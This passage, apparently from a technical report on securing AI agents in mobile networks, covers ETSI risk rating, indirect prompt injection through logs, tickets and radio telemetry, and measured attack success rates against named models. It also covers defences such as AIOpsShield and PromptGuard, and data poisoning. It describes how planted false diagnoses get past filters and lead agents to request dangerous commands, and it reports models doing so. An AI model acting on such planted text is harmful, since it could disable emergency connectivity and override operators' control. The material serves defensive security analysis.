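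These flaws matter to an operator that puts an agent in its core, even though none of them is in a language model. An attacker who crashes a component causes genuine alarms, and the agent may respond by trying to repair something that works. A misled agent inside the trusted zone can also send messages to components that barely check them. Fierce Network's *AI agents expose 5G core security risks for telecom operators* recommends protecting internal interfaces in the same way as internet-facing ones, with authentication, separation between network segments and validation of every message. It also warns that attackers can use AI agents to find flaws at the same scale.

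### How ETSI rates a threat

An operator can't close every opening at once, so it has to decide which ones matter most. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes a method for this, called threat, vulnerability and risk analysis. The current edition is ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and protocols; Part 1* (2025), also numbered TS 102 165-1. An analyst who follows it takes ten steps:

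1. Define the scope: where the system ends, which interfaces cross its boundary, and why the analysis leaves anything out.
2. State the security objectives in broad terms, such as keeping the service available or subscriber data confidential.
3. Turn the objectives into requirements that someone can test.
4. List the assets, which include equipment, people and information, and rate the impact of a successful attack on each from 1 to 3.
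5. Look for weaknesses, ways to exploit them, and people who might try. The analyst assumes at first that every asset has weaknesses.
6. Estimate how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do.
7. Multiply likelihood by impact to get the risk.
8. Identify countermeasures, which either remove a weakness through redesign or mask it with extra protection.
9. Compare the costs and benefits of the countermeasures, including their effects on daily operation and legal compliance.
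10. Write detailed requirements for the chosen countermeasures.

The analyst can start a step before finishing the previous one. Each countermeasure is a new asset with its own weaknesses, so the analyst repeats the analysis after adding one.

The likelihood estimate starts with how hard the attack is. The analyst scores five factors and adds them up:

$$P = T + E + K + O + Q$$

$T$ is the time needed, from 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months. $E$ is expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts. $K$ is knowledge of the target, from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets. $O$ is opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access. $Q$ is equipment, from 0 for standard to 9 for several bespoke items. A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with only basic abilities could succeed. The higher bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14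 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high.

The analyst then judges how motivated and capable the likely attacker is, which gives a threat level from negligible to critical. A lookup table combines this level with the band for $P$ to give a likelihood $L$ of 1, 2 or 3. The final calculation is

$$I=\min(3,\ A+N)\qquad R=L\times I$$

where $A$ is the impact on the asset, $N$ adds up to 2 points for repeated attacks, and $R$ is the risk. A risk of 1 or 2 is minor, 3 or 4 is major, and 6 or 9 is critical.

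ETSI makes an exception for attacks that take years to develop, such as breaking today's encryption with a quantum computer. The analyst adds up how long the asset must stay secure, how long it will take to replace its protection, and how long to develop trust in the replacement. If the total is longer than attackers need to break the current protection, the risk is critical regardless of the score from the five factors.

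### A vocabulary for AI threats

An analyst has to describe an attack path before rating it. In March 2025 ETSI published an AI threat ontology, TS 104 050, for this purpose. An ontology lists the kinds of things in a field, their properties and the relationships between them.

The risk method sorts threats into a tree, in which forgery is a kind of manipulation and manipulation is a kind of threat. Some attacks on AI fit into the tree easily. Data poisoning, for example, is a way of corrupting information. But a tree is poor at showing attacks with several stages, or trust that runs in only one direction. The ontology can express both, because it links things through statements with a subject, a verb and an object. For the router example, the statements might be:

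- A customer writes a ticket.
- The agent reads the ticket.
- The agent changes the router.
- The router connects twelve base stations.

Together, the statements describe a path from the customer to the base stations. Removing the third statement breaks that path, unless an engineer connects the two ends by applying the agent's drafts.

The ontology covers AI as both an attacker and a target. An annex to the risk method sorts attacks on AI by whether they make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. A misleading ticket is a "do" attack, since the customer controls the model's input but not the model. Data poisoning is a "learn" attack, and extracting subscriber records from a model is a "reveal" attack.

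This vocabulary helps analysts avoid missing a path, but it doesn't help them estimate how likely anyone is to use it. ETSI also wrote TS 104 050 for narrow AI, meaning software for specific, predefined tasks. An agent that can write any request its tools accept has many more possible third statements than an analyst can list.

### From a customer's ticket to a router

Suppose a customer can describe a fault in free text, and the agent that reads the ticket can change the router without any further check. The attacker wants the agent to disconnect the twelve base stations. The table shows ratings for this attack on ETSI's scale before and after the operator removes the agent's write permission, so that an engineer has to apply any change. The scores are illustrative judgements.

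| | Agent can change the router | Agent can only read and draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two weeks: 2 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 8, basic | 17, moderate |
| Threat level | Moderate | Moderate |
| Likelihood | Very likely: 3 | Possible: 2 |
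| Impact | High: 3 | High: 3 |
| Risk | 9, critical | 6, critical |

Once write permission is in place, the attacker needs a computer, some skill, a rough idea of what the agent can do and time for a few attempts. The threat rating is based on a moderately motivated attacker with modest resources. The impact is high because people near the base stations might be unable to call for help.

If the model has no write permission, the attacker also has to fool an engineer. This takes more expertise and enough knowledge of the network to make the harmful change look reasonable. The impact stays the same, because the base stations go down whoever applies the change. ETSI treats impact as mostly fixed unless the system's purpose or design changes.

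So removing the permission lowers the risk but leaves it critical. The lower rating assumes that the engineer checks the draft. If she approves whatever the agent suggests, the attack is almost as easy as before. A smaller risk also remains, because a false ticket can still waste her time. Its impact is low but it is very likely, so the risk is 1 × 3 = 3, or major.

### How firm are these ratings?

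The critical rating with write permission is fairly robust. The risk stays at 9 if the threat level is lowered from moderate to low, and falls to 6, which is still critical, if the impact is lowered to medium.

Without the permission, the rating is much less stable. One analyst might say that the attacker doesn't need sensitive knowledge, because the agent can look up the device names and address ranges itself. The knowledge score would then fall from 7 to 3 and the total from 17 to 13. The attack would become "likely", and the risk would return to 9, its value before the permission was removed. Another analyst might keep the total at 17 but expect a less capable attacker. The threat level would then drop to low, the attack would become "unlikely" and the risk would fall to 3.

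Attacks that use AI are even harder to score. ETSI suggests treating the motivation behind a fully automated attack as very high, because the software has no other purpose. In the read-only case, this raises the threat level to severe and the risk to 9. But ETSI tells analysts to count specialist AI software as bespoke equipment, because it needs its own training data. This adds 7 points, which makes the attack look harder and brings the risk back to 6. The advice seems out of date for general-purpose models, since Lin and colleagues analysed the 22 known flaws with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent that needs no training data from its user.

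The analysts could all defend their scores because likelihood on this scale is a matter of judgement. ETSI acknowledges that there is no probabilistic way to determine an attacker's motivation. The scores aren't probabilities. "Likely" and "very likely" both score 3, and an attack that scores 3 isn't necessarily three times as likely as one that scores 1. Researchers have measured how often planted text misleads agents in tests, but the formula doesn't include a success rate. Operators can use the method to compare two designs and record the reasons for a decision, but not to estimate how many harmful changes to expect in a year.

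A rating can also go out of date when nobody has changed the network. ETSI tells analysts to consider how an AI system's behaviour might change over time, and to review their conclusions after any change inside or outside the system. When a supplier updates the model behind an agent, a malicious ticket that worked on the old version may fail on the new one, or the reverse. The operator may not notice, because a language model can give different answers to the same input even without an update, and ETSI warns that such small variations can hide deliberate tampering. The operator would have to repeat its attack tests after every update to know whether the scores for time and expertise still hold. The permissions on the agent's router account, by contrast, stay the same until the operator changes them.

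## How can a log line or a ticket lead to a harmful network change?

The main study of how often false text in logs misleads agents was done with cloud software. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of trials. The models in that study are old by 2026 standards, and some newer ones do much better, though results vary widely between models and tests.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

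Indirect prompt injection misleads a model through text it reads during a task, rather than through its user's request. It resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

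A language model does not firmly separate an engineer's request from a stranger's words in a log. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) explains that a model takes in one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can label some passages as untrusted and train models to give them less weight. This makes attacks harder, but a model can still follow instructions in those passages. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

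He recommends adapting the remedy for Hardy's compiler by giving a model only the permissions of the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a customer's ticket then couldn't change a router, because the customer can't. The rule works well for tickets but is awkward for logs. An agent needs logs for most diagnoses, and if they contain text from outsiders, it would lose its write permission before it could make a repair. The operator would have to give up automatic repairs or remove that text from the logs first.

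### How outsiders' words get into logs

When a request fails, software usually records what the person asked for so that engineers can find out why. If somebody tries to log in with a made-up username, the username may go into the log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists other fields that outsiders can control without an account, including web addresses, domain names and the line in which a browser identifies itself. For telecom, Gajjar and Shah add the data that phones send about themselves and text from different suppliers' interfaces. A customer's ticket consists entirely of text written by an outsider.

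This weakness has already appeared in a commercial product. In December 2024, the security company Tenable told Google that outsiders could mislead Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises cloud logs, by planting text in those logs. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), a customer who asked about recent activity could receive a link to a fraudulent website. The customer would see the planted text only by opening the full details of the log entry.

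By March 2025, Google had put in place a fix that stops the assistant from displaying clickable links in log summaries. This deals with the fraudulent links, but the assistant presumably still reads text written by outsiders. Tenable rated the flaw's severity as medium and reported no attacks on real customers.

### A harmful repair that looks correct

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, is the main study of this problem. AIOps is the use of AI to run IT systems. The paper came out in August 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

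The attack plants a false explanation of the fault instead of telling the agent to abandon its task. If the explanation were true, the harmful repair would be the right one, so the agent continues its repair task and treats the false explanation as the answer. In the router example, a false log entry might make the correct address range look like the cause of the outage.

The researchers assumed an attacker with no account on the system and no knowledge of which model it used. They tested three applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. Each ran as small cooperating programs, as many commercial cloud systems do. The two agents tested could read telemetry and run commands. One was a simple ReAct loop, and the other, Flash, also supervised its own workflow and learned from past failures. Each agent was tested with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

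The attacker wanted one of three repairs: adding an untrusted software source, going back to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 resulting combinations five times.

| Trials | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All 180 | 90% |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| ReAct agent | 91% |
| Flash agent | 89% |
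| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Untrusted software source | 88% |
| Older, vulnerable version | 93% |
| Weaker security setting | 88% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer matched the repair the attacker wanted, even if the agent didn't carry out the repair. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether the two matched. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

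The hotel service was the hardest to attack because outsiders could affect only one kind of record, which stored web addresses in an encoding that garbled the planted text, but four out of five attacks still worked. Combining the better agent, Flash, with the better model, GPT-4.1, didn't help much either, as attacks still succeeded in 82 per cent of trials. When the alerts were switched off and this agent inspected the systems on a schedule, attacks succeeded in 11 out of 15 runs, but 15 runs are too few to show a real difference.

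Pasquini and colleagues also tried cruder attacks on the social network with GPT-4o, the model that was easier to fool. They used ten standard injection phrases from public sources, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in about 54 per cent of runs and ignored it in most of the others. An operator who tested an agent only with well-known phrases like these could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

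The agents also made the attacker's false explanations more convincing. They often looked up real details, such as the exact software version in use, and added them. An engineer reviewing the proposal would see accurate facts that an outsider couldn't have known, and might trust the rest.

### Why general filters missed it

Several companies sell or give away filters that scan text for prompt injection before a model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues tested two of these, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, along with a research system called DataSentinel, on the planted telemetry. The two company filters flagged none of it, and DataSentinel caught 15 per cent. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text.

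These filters look for text written to take control of the model. A false diagnosis looks like the ordinary notes that engineers write to each other, so a filter has little to recognise. David C makes the related point that lists of forbidden phrases are unreliable because an attacker can reword the same idea in endless ways.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) found that the log format can hide an attack from filters. He placed 32 attacks in realistic cloud records. Microsoft's filter caught one, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one. All three detected the same text when he removed the surrounding log. Amazon's filter didn't check the logs because it didn't inspect the results of tool calls.

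### Removing the outsiders' words

Pasquini and colleagues designed AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it, without having to judge whether the text is malicious. This works because most telemetry has a predictable structure and the exact words an outsider typed seldom matter to the diagnosis.

Before the agent goes live, the operator sends a harmless marker through every public input and searches the telemetry for it. An outsider could insert other text wherever the marker appears. The software then creates a template for each kind of entry, recording which fields are untrusted. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. A language model drafts many of these, and the researchers recommend that a person check them.

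Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still link fifty failed logins to one user. Engineers can still read the original logs.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. However, AIOpsShield finds untrusted fields with the same tool that the researchers used to plant text, so the test was unlikely to reveal any field that the tool missed. The researchers also did not adapt their attacks to the defence.

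To measure AIOpsShield's effect on normal work, the researchers ran Flash, using GPT-4.1, three times on each of 12 tasks with no attack. Flash succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. This is encouraging, but a test this small could miss a moderate loss. Flash failed five of the tasks every time even without the defence, so those tasks couldn't have shown any harm. The tasks also involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and a missing database user.

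### What this defence can't cover

AIOpsShield replaces untrusted text, so it isn't much use for free-text tickets, where the customer's words are the evidence. In the ticket "no signal at the hospital since Tuesday night", it would remove the place, the time and the symptom, leaving the agent with nothing to check. The agents in FaulT-Bench made the most false diagnoses on tickets with nothing to check. An operator could instead extract a few checkable facts, such as the place and time, into fixed fields and discard the rest. Those facts might still be false, but the agent could compare them with the network's own records.

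Some logs also contain free text that no template can reliably separate, and the defence doesn't cover other inputs, such as an altered manual or a malicious tool.

False equipment reports could also mislead a language model, even if they contain no planted instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes how an attacker could mislead a coding agent this way if it chooses software libraries according to how often they have worked. The attacker sends false reports that the secure libraries failed and a malicious one succeeded, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one.

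A compromised base station could mislead a network agent in much the same way by sending false traffic counters. The numbers would be in the right format, so AIOpsShield would let them through. The paper suggests comparing the events each source sent with those that arrived, and checking whether one source accounts for an unusual share of the failures. In the router example, traffic records from the core could show whether the twelve base stations were really cut off.

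### Do newer models resist better?

Shah tested eight models in April 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each acted as a debugging assistant with access to cloud records and could request any command. His software intercepted the commands, so none ran. Each model went through 160 attack trials, five for each of 32 attacks, and 50 trials with harmless records.

| Model | Requested the planted command | Requested any dangerous command | Requested a dangerous command from harmless records | Requested the planted command when told only to report |
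|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet's score of zero understates the risk. It never copied the planted command, but it requested other dangerous commands in 19 per cent of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones. Opus requested dangerous commands about as often after reading harmless records as after reading malicious ones, so an operator would have to worry about it even without an attacker.

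Detecting an attack didn't always prevent harm either. Sonnet detected something suspicious in 72 per cent of trials. In one case, Gemini removed an obviously malicious part of a command but still requested the rest, which would have changed a live setting.

The last column shows that telling a model not to act helps a great deal, but Llama still requested the planted command in 30 per cent of trials. Removing the tool that runs commands would be more reliable than asking the model not to use it.

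Shah worked alone, wrote the attacks himself and identified dangerous commands with simple pattern matching. He didn't test any commercial agents, which may have fewer permissions. GPT-4o is the only model tested in both his study and that of Pasquini and colleagues. Attacks on it succeeded 96 per cent of the time in their study and 52.5 per cent in his. The two studies used different attacks and defined success differently, so better models can't explain the whole gap between Sonnet's zero and the earlier 90 per cent.

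Larger tests of general-purpose agents also found big differences between models. He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 per cent, an attacker who kept trying would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

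A newer model isn't necessarily safer. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of general agents, attacks succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time against GPT-5, 12.6 per cent against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4 per cent against both the small GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the share of tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent under attack, so an attacker who only wants to delay a repair could succeed even if the agent doesn't follow the attacker's instructions.

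### How far do these results apply to telecom?

Any agent that reads untrusted text has this basic weakness. How much harm it could cause in telecom depends on who can write to the logs, what the agent is allowed to do and who approves its changes.

Outsiders can probably write less text into radio and transport telemetry than into a website's logs. Many alarms consist of codes, counters and device names that the equipment generates, and a field that accepts only numbers can't hold a false explanation. But operators also run customer portals, apps and ticketing systems, and much of a modern core runs on the same kind of cloud software as the test applications. The results apply most directly to these systems. The hotel service shows that even one awkward text field may be enough for an attack.

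AIOpsShield may suit telecom telemetry well because so much of it is structured. Setup would be harder, though, because an operator has equipment from several suppliers and a software update can change a log's format. The operator would have to find the untrusted fields on a test network and check them again after updates, or some text would get past the old templates.

Limited permissions currently help protect operators. Most published network systems, like NTT DOCOMO's, can only advise, whereas the agents in the cloud study could run general commands. The most successful attack in that study got agents to go back to an older version. This is also worrying for telecom, because engineers routinely undo changes to repair a fault.

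A read-only agent that answers customers' tickets could also leak information such as network maps or customer records, which Bose and Adyapak expect attackers to ask for.

Approval matters because the 90 per cent counts proposals, not changes. For an agent that needs approval, the chance that an attack changes the network is roughly

$$p_{\text{change}}=p_{\text{proposal}}\times p_{\text{approval}}$$

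where $p_{\text{proposal}}$ is the chance that the agent proposes the attacker's repair, and $p_{\text{approval}}$ is the chance that an engineer then approves it. If the first were 90 per cent and engineers approved one harmful proposal in ten, 9 per cent of attacks would get through. If they approved nine in ten, 81 per cent would. None of these studies measured how often engineers would approve.

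There is some reason to worry about that second number. Pandey and Bhujang tested a security assistant that had no tools and could only label log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, with artificial logs. Attacks succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time on average without defences, and 11.8 per cent with the strongest defence. Summaries were the most vulnerable. The most effective attack made the assistant leave out or play down an intrusion in 96 per cent of summaries, and still did so in 38 per cent when the assistant could choose only from fixed responses.

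An engineer who sees only the agent's summary would be approving a change based on text that an outsider had influenced. In the router example, she could instead compare the two configurations and read the original alarms, but this would take time that the agent was meant to save.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) comes closer to telecom by testing injection attacks on network operations agents and comparing defences. However, a benchmark can't show how carefully a tired engineer reviews proposals after reading dozens of them on a night shift.

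## What changes when the AI acts inside the radio or core network?

An engineer can stop a harmful repair if the agent has to wait for her approval. But some control loops in the radio network finish in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each decision. In a laboratory experiment where a language model allocated radio capacity, planted text kept the highest-priority phone from getting the capacity it needed.

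### Two controllers

A traditional base station is a closed product from one supplier. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), the base station consists of a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit that communicate over published interfaces, so an operator can combine products from several suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, an association of operators and equipment makers, writes the specifications.

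O-RAN also lets outside software control the radio network. This software takes the form of small applications that run on two controllers. Gajjar and Shah describe how the work divides between them:

| | Near-real-time controller | Non-real-time controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one loop | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | More than 1 second |
| Location | Near the base stations | In the central management system |
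| Applications | xApps | rApps |
| Typical work | Steering traffic between cells, aiming radio beams, reducing interference | Setting policies, training models, analysing past data |

The slower controller sends policies to the faster one over an interface called A1. For example, an rApp might set a policy that gives ambulance crews priority over video streaming. An xApp would then apply that policy from moment to moment as traffic changes, reading measurements from a shared database and sending commands to the base stations.

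A loop that runs once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, and one that runs every 10 milliseconds makes 8.64 million. An engineer needs several seconds to read a proposal. If she took ten seconds to notice a problem and switch off the xApp, the faster loop would already have acted 1,000 times. People therefore have to set the limits in advance, as they do for self-organising networks. They might limit how much capacity an xApp can move from one group of users to another.

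### An attack on a radio controller

A network slice is a virtual network with its own service targets that shares physical equipment with other slices. An operator might run one slice for ambulances and another for ordinary phones. Slice isolation means heavy traffic or a fault in one slice doesn't take capacity promised to another.

Wang, Wu and colleagues presented *PROMPTGUARD* in February 2026 at FutureG, a workshop at the NDSS security conference. They reported an attack on an xApp that uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to divide radio capacity between slices. Their testbed had two phones in separate slices. The high-priority phone requested 30 megabits per second (Mbps) and the other requested 10.

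The researchers scored the service to the high-priority phone with this formula:

$$U=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.9(\hat\sigma-30+6.5)}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the speed the phone actually gets, in Mbps. A score of at least 0.6 is acceptable, which requires about 24 Mbps. A speed of 25 Mbps scores 0.79, but 15 Mbps scores less than 0.001. An attacker can therefore make the phone's service unacceptable without disconnecting it, by getting the model to ignore the difference in priority.

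Wang and colleagues assumed that the equipment, the controller and the model itself were all secure. The attacker could only add text to the telemetry and background information that the model reads. Messages carrying this text had valid credentials and the right format, so ordinary security checks would let them through. The text could contain false status reports, instructions, or an attempt to make the model ignore its rules.

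The paper doesn't show how an outsider would get the text into the controller. One possible route is a malicious xApp, which ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) warns could impersonate a legitimate one and alter information. Another might be the data that phones send about themselves.

At the start of the test, the two slices received equal capacity, which gave the high-priority phone only 15 Mbps. The model then began shifting capacity between them, and the attack came about 70 seconds later. Without a defence, the phone's speed didn't recover properly. Two statistical detectors, one for unusual wording and one for erratic decisions, didn't solve the problem either. With the researchers' own defence, PromptGuard, the phone kept 25 Mbps.

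The experiment shows that text can undermine slice isolation by changing who gets capacity. It didn't test whether one slice's data could leak into another.

### How much does the defence prove?

PromptGuard is a separate xApp that uses its own language model to read all input before the controlling model does. PromptGuard separates descriptions from instructions and estimates the probability that the instructions are unauthorised. If the estimate is 0.7 or higher, it can remove the instructions and pass on the rest, isolate the source, or hand control to a fixed formula.

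The fixed formula is a sensible fallback because it can't follow planted instructions, but it would still use a false measurement. If an attacker reports that the ambulance slice is idle, PromptGuard may also pass this on as an ordinary description because it contains no instruction to remove. Wang and colleagues include false status reports in their list of attacks but don't give separate results for them.

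PromptGuard's model also has to read the attacker's text, which might mislead it too. The researchers left the study of attacks designed to evade the defence to future work.

The PromptGuard paper claims high accuracy and says the system meets O-RAN's time limits, but it reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or response time. The test used GPT-4o through a remote university service, and the interval between decisions depended on how long the model took to answer. It is therefore unclear whether one language model can reliably respond within a second, let alone two models run in sequence.

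PromptGuard worked better with GPT-4o than with o3, an OpenAI model designed for multi-step reasoning. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o's training to prioritize system rules over other text, though they didn't test that explanation. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason for operators to test the specific model they plan to use, even if it has a reputation for better reasoning.

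### False measurements in the core

The 5G core has a standard component for analysing data, the network data analytics function (NWDAF). It collects data from other core functions and from management software, and returns statistics and predictions. It might predict how busy a network slice will be or report that a phone is behaving abnormally. Conventional statistics or machine learning can be enough for this, so NWDAF doesn't need a language model.

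Other network functions can act on NWDAF's predictions automatically. One sets priorities and speed limits, another chooses slices for phones, and a third manages the phones' data sessions. A false measurement can therefore cause a harmful change even though NWDAF itself changes nothing.

Suppose a compromised core function reports too few users on the ambulance slice. NWDAF then predicts low demand, and management software gives some of the slice's capacity to ordinary phones. When ambulance crews begin sending video to a hospital, the slice is too congested to carry it. If false reports instead make the slice look full, the core might turn away new sessions when there is plenty of room.

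This kind of error is hard to notice because the other functions may receive only the prediction, without the measurements behind it. Several of them may produce consistent results only because they all rely on NWDAF. A troubleshooting agent that queried NWDAF to confirm its diagnosis could get the same false answer. Traffic counters from the base stations would be a better check, if NWDAF didn't use them for its prediction.

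3GPP's main security specification for 5G, TS 33.501, sets out how core functions authenticate each other and authorise requests, and which functions may obtain the data and trained models used for analytics. These controls make it harder for an impostor to send false data, but they protect less against a legitimate function that is faulty or compromised, because its credentials are genuine. Lin and colleagues' work on core components that accept whatever they receive suggests that this is a realistic concern.

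Replacing a language model with a conventional model removes the risk from planted instructions, but not the risk from misleading data. *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* (2025), a journal paper on O-RAN, demonstrates an attack on a traffic-steering machine-learning model.

### What the O-RAN specifications require

In June 2025, ETSI republished three security documents written by the O-RAN Alliance, including the threat analysis TR 104 106, without taking responsibility for their accuracy. The Alliance continues to revise its specifications, so an operator should check for newer editions before relying on these.

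The threat analysis has a short chapter on machine learning that lists three threats: poisoned training data, an altered or leaking model, and a public model that hides malicious behaviour. None of them involves prompt injection, which misleads a model through the text it reads while working. This omission is surprising for 2025, because ENISA's *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024), a set of slides from an event of the EU's cybersecurity agency, had already named prompt injection as a threat to AI in mobile networks.

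Another chapter describes a threat more like the attack on the language-model xApp. It warns that an attacker could corrupt "enrichment information", extra data that helps the controllers make decisions and may come from sources outside the operator's control. ETSI doesn't discuss what would happen if a language model read instructions in this data.

Some of the risk ratings also need updating. The threat analysis rates tampering with A1 policies as a high risk because the O-RAN Alliance "has not specified yet any A1 security measures". But ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), published in the same month as TS 104 104, contains several. The risk may still be high, but the stated reason is out of date.

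TS 104 104 has no chapter on AI, so a language-model xApp has to meet the same requirements as any other xApp. It needs a unique identity and a certificate, and it should have only the permissions its job requires. These rules limit what a misled model can do.

The document also requires the faster controller to detect and defend against "content-related attacks" on three of its interfaces. ETSI gives injection and buffer overflow, two long-standing ways of attacking software, as the most common examples. An operator could interpret this requirement to include prompt injection, but the document doesn't explain how to detect a misleading sentence.

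The rules for A1 policies are more specific. The faster controller must check that each policy has the expected structure, that its values are valid and that policies aren't arriving too quickly. It must record a security event if any check fails. These checks would catch a policy that gave a slice 140 per cent of the capacity. They wouldn't necessarily catch one that gave ambulances 10 per cent and video streaming 90, because both values are valid. The same problem arose with the router, which accepted an address range that was valid but wrong.

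The third document, ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025), or TS 104 105, is more than 170 pages long. Its chapter on machine learning contains one test, less than a page long, for poisoned training data. Other chapters contain tests for passwords, certificates, encryption and input checks, all of which an operator needs. A language-model xApp could pass those tests and still follow instructions planted in its telemetry, so the operator would have to add its own attack tests.

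### Fast control or slower planning?

Gajjar and Shah argue that language models should coordinate the specialised models that control radio networks today. Each of these specialised models has a narrow goal, and the goals can conflict. One model might reduce power to save energy while another tries to increase speeds in the same cell. Specialised models can also fail in situations unlike their training data, and they can't read an operator's written instructions or a supplier's manual.

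ETSI describes conflicts in which two rApps change the same setting, change different settings with opposite effects, or degrade the network through a combination of changes that looks harmless. It says such conflicts are difficult to prevent because nobody can observe all the dependencies. A language model that understood each application's purpose might recognise a conflict that a simple rule would miss.

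That benefit doesn't necessarily require a language model in the fast loop. O-RAN already provides for a conflict-mitigation function that xApps can consult before they act. A language model in the slower controller could write the rules for resolving conflicts, and ordinary software could apply them in milliseconds.

Speed is another obstacle. Gajjar and Shah note that language models often take hundreds of milliseconds to answer, so they don't want them making the fastest decisions. They propose putting large models in the slower controller to interpret instructions and write policies. Smaller, compressed models in the faster controller would adjust the goals and limits of the specialised models, which would still make the millisecond decisions.

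The case for large language models is stronger in the slower controller than in the fast loop. Operators' instructions, manuals and fault reports are all text, and they rarely change from one second to the next. The slower controller also has time to retrieve documents, simulate a policy and ask an engineer about an unusual one. In the fast loop, most inputs are measurements that conventional software can process as numbers. Turning them into sentences for a language model adds delay and gives an attacker a place to insert instructions.

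The best argument for using small language models in the fast loop is that they might adapt without retraining when conditions change in ways nobody planned for, such as when a crowd suddenly leaves a stadium. But a specialised model working within sensible limits could keep the network running for the few seconds the slower controller needs to respond. To justify using a language model instead, its developers would have to show that it does better during those seconds, including when someone is trying to mislead it.

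Slower planning also has dangers. ETSI warns that one false A1 policy can affect a single phone, a group of phones or a whole cell, and that it stays in force until a controller changes or deletes it or the faster controller restarts. A bad policy could therefore affect millions of decisions overnight, whereas a bad decision in the fast loop may last less than a second before the next one replaces it. An operator could reduce this risk by having every policy written by a language model expire after a few minutes unless fresh measurements support renewing it.

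## How can the data and models behind the system be tampered with?

Tampering with the data that a model learns from can affect its behaviour until the operator replaces the model, whereas a misleading log entry affects an agent only while the agent is using it. In experiments from October 2025, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model that had also trained on 260 billion tokens of ordinary text.

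Data poisoning means placing false or malicious material in the data a model learns from. An attacker can do this anywhere along the data supply chain, which runs from the data's sources through collection, labelling and storage to the model.

### One model's data, from source to use

Suppose the operator in the router example builds its own fault-diagnosis model. It downloads a general language model that another company trained on public text, then trains it further on mobile standards, equipment manuals and past tickets labeled with the causes engineers found. It also puts current manuals and procedures in a retrieval store, the collection of documents that retrieval searches. Once the model is in use, it reads live telemetry, and engineers mark its diagnoses right or wrong for use in the next round of training.

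This design is realistic. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) describes trouble tickets as an increasingly viable source of data for AI models. ETSI also expects that a language model with retrieval could write every step of a repair, including the configuration changes.

The table follows the data from its sources to the finished model. The last two columns give plausible cases, not recorded incidents.

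| Data | Who controls it | How someone could alter it | When anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pretraining text | Website owners, volunteer editors and the model's developer | Publish or edit pages before the developer collects them | Possibly never, because the operator doesn't see this text |
| Standards documents | Standards bodies and websites that host copies | Replace a copy with an altered or outdated one | When someone compares it with the official version |
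| Vendor manuals | The supplier, and staff who convert the files to text | Change a command or a recommended software version | When an engineer tries the command on a test network |
| Past tickets | Customers, contractors and staff | Report faults that never happened, or edit old tickets | In an audit, if the network's own records still exist |
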